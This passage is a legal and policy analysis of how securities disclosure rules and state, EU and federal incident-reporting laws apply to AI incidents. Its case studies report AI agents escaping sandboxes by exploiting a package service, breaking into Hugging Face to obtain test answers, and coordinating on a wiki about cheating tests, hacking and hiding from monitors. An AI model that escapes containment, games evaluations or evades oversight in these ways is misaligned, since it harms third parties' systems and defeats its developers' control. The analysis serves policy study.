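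F5's announcement came with its October security update, which covered 44 newly listed flaws, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025). The firm also reported that internet scans had found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems. CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies on the day of the filing, and Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that British authorities had issued an alert too. F5 did not explain why it had needed the delay, but customers at least had fixes and instructions when attackers could read the news on October 15.

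Because of the delay, many customers probably spent 67 days unaware that a foreign state had information about weaknesses in their equipment. F5 said it knew of no critical undisclosed flaws and of no attacks using any undisclosed flaws. If the flaws had been worse, an early warning might have helped customers more than it helped other attackers, because customers could have disconnected their equipment.

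An approved delay also does not settle whether the company was prompt in deciding that the incident was material. Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors, has been looking into when F5 made that decision. If F5 followed the rule, the September 12 finding means it decided no earlier than September 8, a month after discovering the intrusion.

The Justice Department does not appear to have published a count of its findings. Item 1.05 does not require a company to mention a past delay when it files, and refused requests may never become public. More than a hundred companies have reported incidents, and two delays are known. This suggests that delays are rare, but it does not show how often the department refuses a request.

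### Duties that continue during a delay

The Attorney General's finding postpones only the disclosure that Item 1.05 requires. A 120-day delay will usually span at least one quarterly or annual report. If that report describes a breach as something that might happen, the company risks telling the kind of half-truth that investors sued Alphabet for over Google+. Its lawyers would have to write risk factors that neither mislead investors nor reveal the incident.

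The ban on trading while holding undisclosed material news still applies during a delay, so the company may have to postpone a planned share sale or buyback. Stock exchange rules also apply, and listed companies in Europe and Hong Kong have separate disclosure duties with their own grounds for delay.

### Older exemptions

Companies that work with classified information have another exemption, Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It forbids them to include information in an SEC filing if a government agency has classified it to protect national defense or foreign policy, and it has no 120-day limit. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, this rule is separate from the Attorney General's delay and takes precedence over it.

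Rule 0-6 would be of limited use in an AI emergency. The company must first show the information to the agency concerned, then replace anything it omits from its filing with the agency's written statement that the information is classified or that a decision on classification is pending. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, also restricts classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A private developer's discovery that its own commercial model has broken into other companies' computers would not ordinarily qualify. An intelligence agency's tip about who took a stolen model could qualify, but omitting the tip would not excuse the company from reporting the theft.

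Section 13(b)(3) of the same act is even narrower. Congress added it in 1977, when it began requiring listed companies to keep accurate accounting records and adequate internal accounting controls. The section excuses a company from those two duties if it is cooperating with a federal agency on a national security matter under a specific written directive from the agency head. The agency head must issue the directive under the President's authority, and it expires after a year unless the agency renews it.

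In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence authority to issue these directives. The exemption does not cover Form 8-K or the rules against fraud, although some press coverage suggested that companies could now hide secret work from investors. An AI company might use a directive to disguise an intelligence agency's payments in its accounts, but not to avoid reporting that someone had stolen its model.

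### Three AI cases

The Justice Department's guidelines do not mention AI. Their categories all describe cases in which someone has attacked a computer system and news of the attack would help the attackers, encourage imitators or expose government secrets. Some AI incidents fit that description much better than others.

**Stolen model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers its developer produces by training it. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's monitoring, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If thieves used an unpatched flaw to take the weights, the company could ask for a delay until it had a fix, but a request on those grounds would probably fail if they had bribed an employee instead.

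The category for sensitive government information looks promising, since the government might well consider the weights of a leading model sensitive. But the company would also have to show that disclosure would open the weights or the system to *further* attack, which is harder once the thieves have their copy. An agency preparing to seize the servers that hold the copy would have the best argument for delay, because the announcement could prompt the thieves to move it. If the thieves later make more copies or send the weights abroad, seizure becomes impractical, and the department would probably refuse another delay even though the stolen model is as dangerous as before.

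Suppose a developer's model discovers a serious unpatched flaw in software that banks and hospitals use. If nobody has exploited the flaw, the developer has probably had no cybersecurity incident, so Item 1.05 requires no filing and there is nothing to delay. If intruders have used it to enter the developer's own systems, the case matches the Justice Department's example of an unpatched vulnerability. The department might still refuse a delay if the company could report the intrusion in general terms, since Item 1.05 lets companies omit technical details that would impede their response.

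The case is harder if intruders steal the developer's list of flaws before anyone has fixed them. This closely resembles what happened to F5, except that F5 could write and distribute the fixes for its own products. An AI developer's list might cover products from hundreds of other companies. The developer would have to wait for all of them, and some might need more than 120 days.

The US government might be able to delay disclosure if an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, has left its developer's control and is running on other organizations' computers without permission. If the agent has reached a power grid or another critical system, the Justice Department's category for ongoing repairs could apply. The department was surely thinking of human intruders who might follow the news, but an agent with internet access could also read a Form 8-K and change its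 behavior. The category for government operations might also apply if officials were about to seize the computers running the agent. That category requires "ongoing illicit cyber activity", and lawyers could argue about whether the actions of an agent without any human's instructions qualify.

There would also be a strong argument for publishing, because the owners of other computers could look for the agent only if they knew about it, and a public announcement would reach more of them than private calls. The department might settle on a partial delay that let the company warn the public but withhold how investigators were tracking the agent.

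None of the categories covers public panic, a market crash or the time governments might need to agree on a joint response. But the guidelines only describe what the department expects, and the rule itself requires just a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In a severe enough emergency, the Attorney General could find that disclosure posed such a risk for a reason the 2023 guidelines don't list. A foreign government that wanted more time would have to persuade a US agency to make the case for a delay, and the company would still have to agree to stay silent.

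## Which AI incidents would the rules force into the open?

A listed US company has a deadline for reporting an AI incident only if the incident fits a Form 8-K category that the SEC wrote for other events, most likely Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents. An alarming AI failure can fall outside that item, often because it harmed someone else's computers.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

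The best test case so far involves two private companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, but got online by exploiting flaws in a service on OpenAI's network that supplied them with software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test.

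Hugging Face announced the intrusion on Thursday, July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and had informed law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack but did not know which model the agent used.

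According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led the company to its agents' activity, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face on July 20. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, five days after the public had heard from Hugging Face, and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

### What a listed victim would have owed

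If Hugging Face had been a listed company, it would plainly have had a cybersecurity incident, since an intruder had run code on its servers and collected its credentials. It is less certain that the incident was material. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data, but it already knew that the intruder had moved through several clusters of production servers, which was probably enough to decide whether the incident was material. Hugging Face is also small for an AI company (investors valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023), and its business depends on developers trusting the files it hosts, so it would probably have had to file.

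The rule would hardly have changed the timing. Hugging Face announced the intrusion the same week it detected it. If its executives had judged the incident material on Monday, July 13, the Form 8-K would have been due on Friday, July 17, a day after the actual announcement. The form would have added a description of the likely financial impact. It would not have revealed whose model was responsible, because Item 1.05 does not require a company to identify its attacker.

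### What a listed developer would have owed

The break-in at Hugging Face ran through OpenAI's systems but endangered Hugging Face's. Item 1.05 would instead have applied to a listed OpenAI because of what the agents did on OpenAI's own network. They gained administrator access to the package service and overloaded it until it failed on July 4. Between July 13 and July 19, they took full control of a research cluster and reached secret credentials for cloud services. These events put the confidentiality and availability of OpenAI's systems at risk.

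OpenAI's lawyers would have had a weak argument that none of this was an "unauthorized" occurrence. OpenAI had started the agents itself and given them hacking tasks, but it had also deliberately isolated them from the internet, and they broke through its controls. The SEC's definition also covers accidents, so it does not require a hostile outsider. Because the agents shared their methods on a message board they had improvised inside the package service, it would be natural to treat their actions as one series of related occurrences.

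If OpenAI had judged the incident material on July 20, its filing would have been due on Friday, July 24, three days after the incident became public. An investor's lawyer might have argued for a much earlier date. OpenAI had opened a security incident on July 5, after the package service failed. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders of the July 5 response did not see the significance of this. If they had, and had judged the events material that day, the deadline would have been July 9, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers.

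That argument relies heavily on hindsight, because few executives would think an outage in an internal package service worth reporting to investors. But OpenAI's employees had the relevant information weeks before its decision-makers understood it, and only the decision-makers could have triggered the four-day disclosure deadline.

If OpenAI had been a listed company, it could have defended treating the incident as either material or immaterial. It reported no effect on customer data or its products, and the consequences it described were mostly internal, such as delayed training runs and tighter controls that slowed research. But the incident threatened its reputation, and two members of Congress soon wrote to the company. OpenAI's lawyers might well have chosen a voluntary report under Item 8.01, since it would have been uncomfortable to call the incident unprecedented in a blog post and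 file nothing.

It was also unclear whether laws other than securities law covered the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it may not have met the definition of a critical safety incident under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

JFrog, which makes the package software that the agents exploited, went public on Nasdaq in 2020. It probably did not have to disclose the incident under Item 1.05. Its product was flawed, but the agents attacked a copy that OpenAI ran on its own network and did not break into JFrog's systems.

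### When the agent harms only outsiders

If the agents had found an open internet connection and done the same damage at Hugging Face without disturbing OpenAI's network, Hugging Face would still have had a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI probably would not have had one, because the agents would have endangered only another company's systems.

In one case, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was evaluating an OpenAI model in an environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. According to OpenAI, the model exploited a basic weakness in a real website, apparently treating the site as part of the simulation, and used credentials it found to operate the site. Only the website's owner clearly had an incident. OpenAI owned neither the website nor the test environment. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI "used" the environment, since the SEC's definition includes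 contractors' computers, but the model does not seem to have endangered the environment itself.

If an incident like the four that Anthropic described in its registration statement left Anthropic's own systems unharmed, the four-day deadline probably would not apply either. Nasdaq would still require prompt disclosure if the incident were material, and Anthropic would have to avoid half-truths about it in later filings.

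Under this reading of Item 1.05, an agent's escape is a reportable type of incident if the agent had to break through its developer's defenses, but perversely may not be if the developer carelessly left the connection open.

### A research finding or a security incident?

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about another episode, in which its agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

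Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue* reproduces the company's full explanation. OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended, "largely as a research question" to discuss in research publications. It considered the wiki episode similar to examples it had already published, but it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because the break-in had "security impact" on OpenAI and others. OpenAI also conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

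OpenAI's distinction is fairly close to the one in Item 1.05, so a listed OpenAI might also have been free to stay silent. Anyone can edit DseWiki, so the edits are hard to call a break-in. A lawyer could argue that the cheating corrupted OpenAI's test results, which are information on its systems, or that the episode belonged to the same series as the Hugging Face attack. The second argument is stronger, because agents in both cases used unauthorized message boards to help each other get around restrictions. Even then, OpenAI would have had to disclose the series only if it judged the series as a whole to be material.

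The label can also affect who hears about an episode. Researchers who regard an agent's behavior as an interesting finding may write it up for a technical publication without telling the lawyers who decide what to file. Listed companies must have procedures for getting such information to the people responsible for disclosure. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, a title insurer, about $490,000 for failing to maintain such procedures. Its security staff had found a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but the executives who approved its public statements did not learn of the finding for months. An AI company could face the same charge if news of escaped agents stayed inside a research team.

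On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Such a policy could itself create legal risk for a listed company. Investors who had read a specific promise to disclose incidents might sue if the company knowingly broke it, though courts often dismiss claims over merely aspirational statements.

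### Stolen model weights

Theft of a model's weights fits Item 1.05 better than any other major AI incident. Copying the weights without permission compromises the confidentiality of information on the developer's systems. The same is true if an employee who was allowed to use the weights, but not to remove them from those systems, takes a copy, or if an AI agent sends a copy of its own weights to an outside server.

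A theft of model weights from a cloud provider's computers could threaten the developer's whole business and still be minor for the provider, unless the thief used a weakness that also exposed other customers.

For a company that mainly sells access to its models, the theft of its best one would very probably be material. Competitors could study it, customers might doubt the company's security, and governments might impose new restrictions. The case for materiality would be weaker if the company was about to replace the model, and there would be little to steal if it had already published the weights.

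A company may be unable to tell from its logs whether intruders who reached the servers holding its model weights also copied them. The intrusion still counts as an incident, because Item 1.05 requires only that information be in jeopardy. Under the test from *Basic*, a 20% chance that the intruders have a copy of the company's main asset could easily be enough to make the incident material.

### Dangerous capabilities and shelved releases

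Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. This is not a cybersecurity incident, because nobody has broken into anything and the model is still under control. No other item on Form 8-K requires the company to report the finding, though it could do so voluntarily under Item 8.01.

A company whose own tests showed that its models gave meaningful help with biological weapons might have to mention the finding in its next scheduled report. Management must discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the company's results, and a capability that could keep a major product off the market might qualify. If the company told investors after the tests that its models gave no such help, it could be liable under Rule 10b-5. Saying nothing would be safer under US law, at least until that report was due.

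Some dangerous capabilities are also good for business. A model that finds software flaws better than any human expert could help criminals, but banks and governments would pay for it. News of such a model could be material because it would *raise* the share price. The company would probably announce the model as a product and describe the danger in a technical appendix.

A decision to postpone or cancel a release on safety grounds does not fit Item 1.05 either, although the event behind the decision might. The day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI revealed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A listed company would have had to consider whether the escape endangered its own systems, but the pause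 was an ordinary business decision.

Such a decision can still move a share price a great deal if investors are counting on the new model. Several disclosure duties could then apply indirectly. A company that had told investors to expect the model in October could not repeat that date once it knew the model would be late. If a large customer canceled a major contract because of the delay, the company might have to report the cancellation under Item 1.02, which covers the termination of material agreements. If the company had to write off a material part of an asset's value, Item 2.06 would apply. Neither item requires the company to explain what the model did in testing.

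### Misuse by a customer

When a customer uses an AI model to run a scam or attack another company, the developer's systems usually work as designed, so the developer has no cybersecurity incident, even if the customer broke its terms of service. A listed company that the customer attacked may have one, but its Form 8-K might not mention AI, because victims often cannot tell what tools an attacker used.

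The answer changes if the misuse endangers the developer's own data. For example, someone might trick a model into revealing other customers' conversations, or use stolen passwords to enter those customers' accounts. The developer would then have an ordinary security incident.

Other misuse reaches investors mainly when it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost sales. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risk factors disclosed by the companies that provided or used the systems. For 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. Most of these incidents involved misuse by a user or another outsider. The paper suggests that companies omit such risks partly because the victims bear the losses and US law largely shields online platforms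 from liability for what others post. AI developers may not have the same protection for what their own models write, so they may have more reason to disclose.

### How a grave event can be small for a very large company

An imaginary conglomerate is worth $2 trillion and earns $100 billion a year. One of its AI agents disables computers at a chain of hospitals, and 60 patients die or are seriously injured. The total damage is $1.2 billion, and the company pays all of it. The incident would exceed the highest threshold in the three state laws on AI incidents, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

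The payment equals 0.06% of the conglomerate's value, or less than five days of its profit. For a company worth $20 billion that earns $1 billion a year, the payment for the same disaster would equal 6% of its value, or more than a year's profit.

*Basic* requires the conglomerate to consider possible later consequences as well as the direct cost. If there is a 10% chance that regulators will suspend its AI models, and a suspension would reduce its value by $100 billion, the expected loss from a suspension is $10 billion. Adding the direct cost brings the total to $11.2 billion, or 0.56% of the company's value. That is still less than the average 0.84% fall after a cyberattack in the study the SEC cited.

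Now suppose the company is worth the same $2 trillion but sells only AI, so a suspension would halve its value. The number of dead and injured patients is the same as in the other versions. A 10% chance of losing $1 trillion adds $100 billion to the expected loss, bringing it to $101.2 billion, or about 5% of the company's value. Almost all of that loss comes from what regulators might do.

A court would not decide materiality on these percentages alone, and a jury might doubt that investors were indifferent to patients' deaths. Executives at even the largest company would probably disclose something. But the example leaves out near misses, which may be the most useful warnings. If the agent had reached the hospitals' computers but stopped before disabling them, the company might have paid almost nothing, and its lawyers could reasonably have argued that the incident was immaterial.

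### What companies have reported so far

Listed companies file many reports about AI, but few of them concern failures. The Social Science Research Council, a New York nonprofit, collected 7,856 AI-related Forms 8-K that 1,741 companies filed between November 1, 2022, and September 18, 2025. Its *Quality over Quantity* (2025) reported that the filings were almost all about commercial matters, such as partnerships, computing contracts and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet each filed between nine and 14, together less than 1% of the total.

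The researchers also found that companies often used Item 8.01 for AI news, and took this as a sign of confusion about where to report it. That inference is doubtful, because Item 8.01 exists for news that fits nowhere else, and a company that uses it for AI may understand the form. The researchers had not yet analyzed the full text of the filings, and counting documents that mention AI cannot show how many incidents companies left out. The team wants a dedicated AI item on Form 8-K. The team's *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) makes a longer case for learning from the cyber rule.

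*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a survey of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, examined how often known AI incidents later appear in the filings of the companies involved. They found 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports. They matched 307 of these to 21 listed US companies. Most of the others involved private companies, individuals, or organizations that they could not identify with enough confidence.

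For each of the 307 incidents, the researchers searched the company's Forms 8-K, 10-K and 10-Q over the following 12 months. Companies specifically identified only four incidents, or 1.3%. In three more cases, the company reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident, which gives an upper bound of seven, or 2.3%. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same technology or type of harm, and this language covered both in only 84 cases. For the remaining 22, the researchers found nothing relevant.

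Most of the seven cases involved a large financial charge or a legal dispute. Zillow, the property website, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. Three cases were at General Motors, including one that involved a $478 million charge for restructuring its self-driving car unit, Cruise. Two cases at Meta and one at Tesla appeared through legal proceedings. None of the seven disclosures is listed as an Item 1.05 filing. The companies did not specifically disclose any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

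The figures offer some support for the idea that large companies can absorb incidents without reporting them. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon had 254 of the incidents and disclosed three, or 1.2%. The other 16 companies had 53 incidents and disclosed four, or 7.5%, but that higher rate depends entirely on General Motors and Zillow, which made all four disclosures. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents and four of the 215 mildest, too few to tell whether severity made a difference.

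Chincholikar and Chawla tested their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 incidents that they had classified as undisclosed, and found nothing they had missed. Their count of seven is less certain, because a second reviewer disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases. Chincholikar and Chawla reviewed those cases again and thought one was specific enough to count alongside the first four. They put the true number between five and seven. This uncertainty barely affects the main finding that about 98% of the incidents never appeared in a filing in any specific way.

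The researchers did not assess whether any incident was material, and many probably were not, so the 98% figure does not mean that companies broke the law that often. They also did not search press releases, company blogs or calls with investors, so they would have missed an announcement like the ones OpenAI and Hugging Face made in July. For an AI emergency, the more important limitation is that the database depends on news reports, so it omits incidents that companies discover internally and never reveal. The study therefore measures what companies file about failures that are already public, and the rate for secret failures could be quite different.

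Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar figure with a larger sample. They combined three databases, matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file with the SEC, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. Their finding is not fully independent, because the AI Incident Database was one of their sources. They also relied on AI models to classify the incidents and filings, though a human reviewer's classifications of a sample closely matched the models' output.

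Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies had become much better at warning about *types* of risk. In 2022, 68% of the incidents belonged to a type the company did not disclose before or after the event. By the first half of 2026, this had fallen to 26%. They found no similar improvement in the reporting of actual incidents.

Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only eight of 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies this large, especially where AI is not the main business.

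About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents in the combined data involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private when the researchers collected the data, so the comparison excluded its incidents.

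## What must AI companies report to governments in confidence, and does a report trigger public disclosure?

A listed AI company may have to report an incident to a government even when it has nothing to file with the SEC. California already requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents in confidence, New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own reporting requirement. A federal law on cyberattacks may add another requirement once its final rule appears. Sending one of these reports neither triggers nor pauses the SEC's four-business-day deadline for public disclosure, but a lawyer may later use the report to show what the company knew.

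### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adopted SB 315 on July 6, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share a template.

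All three bind "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report any critical safety incident, a term that the three laws define in the same words. The text of the California act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
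- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;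 or evade the control of its developer or user. Lost share value does not count toward the property damage threshold.

Only the deception category covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. Arnold and Llerena doubted that it covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They note that deception is hard to define for an AI agent, especially if it depends on what the agent intended. The developer must also judge whether the behavior shows that a catastrophe has become more likely, which may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting laws are supposed to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require developers to have it before they must report.

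The definition also may not cover stolen weights. If thieves copy a listed developer's best model and nobody gets hurt, the developer would very probably have to tell investors under Item 1.05 but might not have to tell the three states. Conversely, if an agent injures people at another company without endangering its developer's own systems, the developer must report to the states, but Item 1.05 probably does not apply.

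### How a state report works

California requires a developer to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to receive the reports. Illinois also allows 72 hours. Its reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

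New York's 72-hour period can start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot postpone the deadline by putting off that determination. Item 1.05 leaves more room for this kind of delay.

The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers may amend it when they learn more, but they do not have to. Arnold and Llerena think officials would need much more, such as how long the developer took to notice the problem and whether any harm is continuing.

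Each state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million before lawmakers amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must also report. A $1 million fine is negligible for a company worth $1.5 trillion, so the embarrassment of the lawsuit probably matters more.

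Normally every three months, large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries might alert officials to a dangerous unreleased model even if it has caused no incident, though possibly months after the developer learned of the danger.

None of the three laws requires a state to alert the federal government. California's officials *may* pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The list omits foreign governments, and the power does not cover the quarterly summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because reports on internal use are perhaps the most likely to matter for national security. New York's more flexible law lets its office send both kinds of document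 to "other governmental entities".

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

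The Act sets no number of days for these reports, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, companies that have signed the code must report within two days if their model was involved in disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to Meta.

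The code's five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights by a human or by the model itself. A signatory whose weights are stolen would therefore have to report the theft to the AI Office, but might not have to report it to California, New York or Illinois.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they receive confidential, but it lets them circulate warnings. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5), which allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with them. Without such an agreement, European officials would find it harder to pass a company's report to US regulators.

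### CIRCIA, the pending federal law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline had raised fears that the government would miss major incidents if reporting stayed voluntary, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*. The law will require covered organizations to report a qualifying incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

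CISA has to finalize its rule before any of this takes effect. It missed an October 2025 deadline, then aimed for September 2026, and sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still under way on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

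It is not yet clear whether the rule will cover AI developers, because the government has not released the draft (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*). The version CISA proposed in 2024 would probably have covered large AI developers. It applied to organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they were too big to count as small businesses or met special criteria for their sector (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). AI is not a separate sector on that list, but AI developers would probably fall under information technology, which is.

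At public meetings in June 2026, many participants urged CISA to drop the size test. An AI developer would then be covered only if it met one of the special criteria. The proposed criteria for information technology included knowingly supplying technology to the federal government, which several AI developers do.

CIRCIA would require even a covered developer to report only incidents it experienced itself, so the law has much the same gap as Item 1.05 when an agent harms only outsiders.

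### Voluntary warnings and company promises

Companies can already report cyber incidents to CISA voluntarily. On November 9, 2026, the agency introduced a more detailed form, which covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking or an insider threat, according to Mascellino. An AI agent that escapes from its own developer could plausibly count as either hacking or an insider threat.

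In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the policies of five large American developers and found commitments to warn governments about dangerous models from only two. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its "ASL-2" standard, the lower of two safety levels it was then using. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share" information with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The institute found no similar promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. The companies may have changed their policies since.

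Both promises are about what a model can do, so they would not clearly cover stolen weights or an escaped agent. Anthropic's most capable models had needed more than ASL-2 protections since May 2025, so officials could not have inferred that anything had gone wrong from a notice that a later model also needed more.

Developers have made more formal arrangements to warn each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. The group's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the arrangement has led to concrete security improvements but does not describe them. The group is still exploring how to share information with governments, and it told a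 workshop in May 2026 that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" (Frontier Model Forum).

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so a private warning from Anthropic to either company could raise a question under Regulation FD unless that company had expressly agreed to keep it confidential.

### The deadlines compared

| Channel | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Status |
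|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Determination or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general | From January 1, 2027 |
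| All three state laws | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As above |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; code is voluntary |
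| CIRCIA: incidents | Reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA | Final rule pending in November 2026 |
| CIRCIA: ransoms | Payment of a ransom | 24 hours | CISA | Final rule pending in November 2026 |
| Voluntary notice | The company's own choice | None | Any agency | Available now |

### Does telling a government start the four-day clock?

A report to a government does not start the disclosure deadline under Item 1.05, which runs from the company's own determination that the incident is material. The SEC's staff addressed part of this question in December 2023 in answer 104B.04, which Gerding quoted to reassure companies. The staff said that consulting the Justice Department about a national-security delay does not by itself make an incident material, because materiality depends on all the facts. They said the same about consulting the FBI, CISA or any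 other law enforcement or national security agency.

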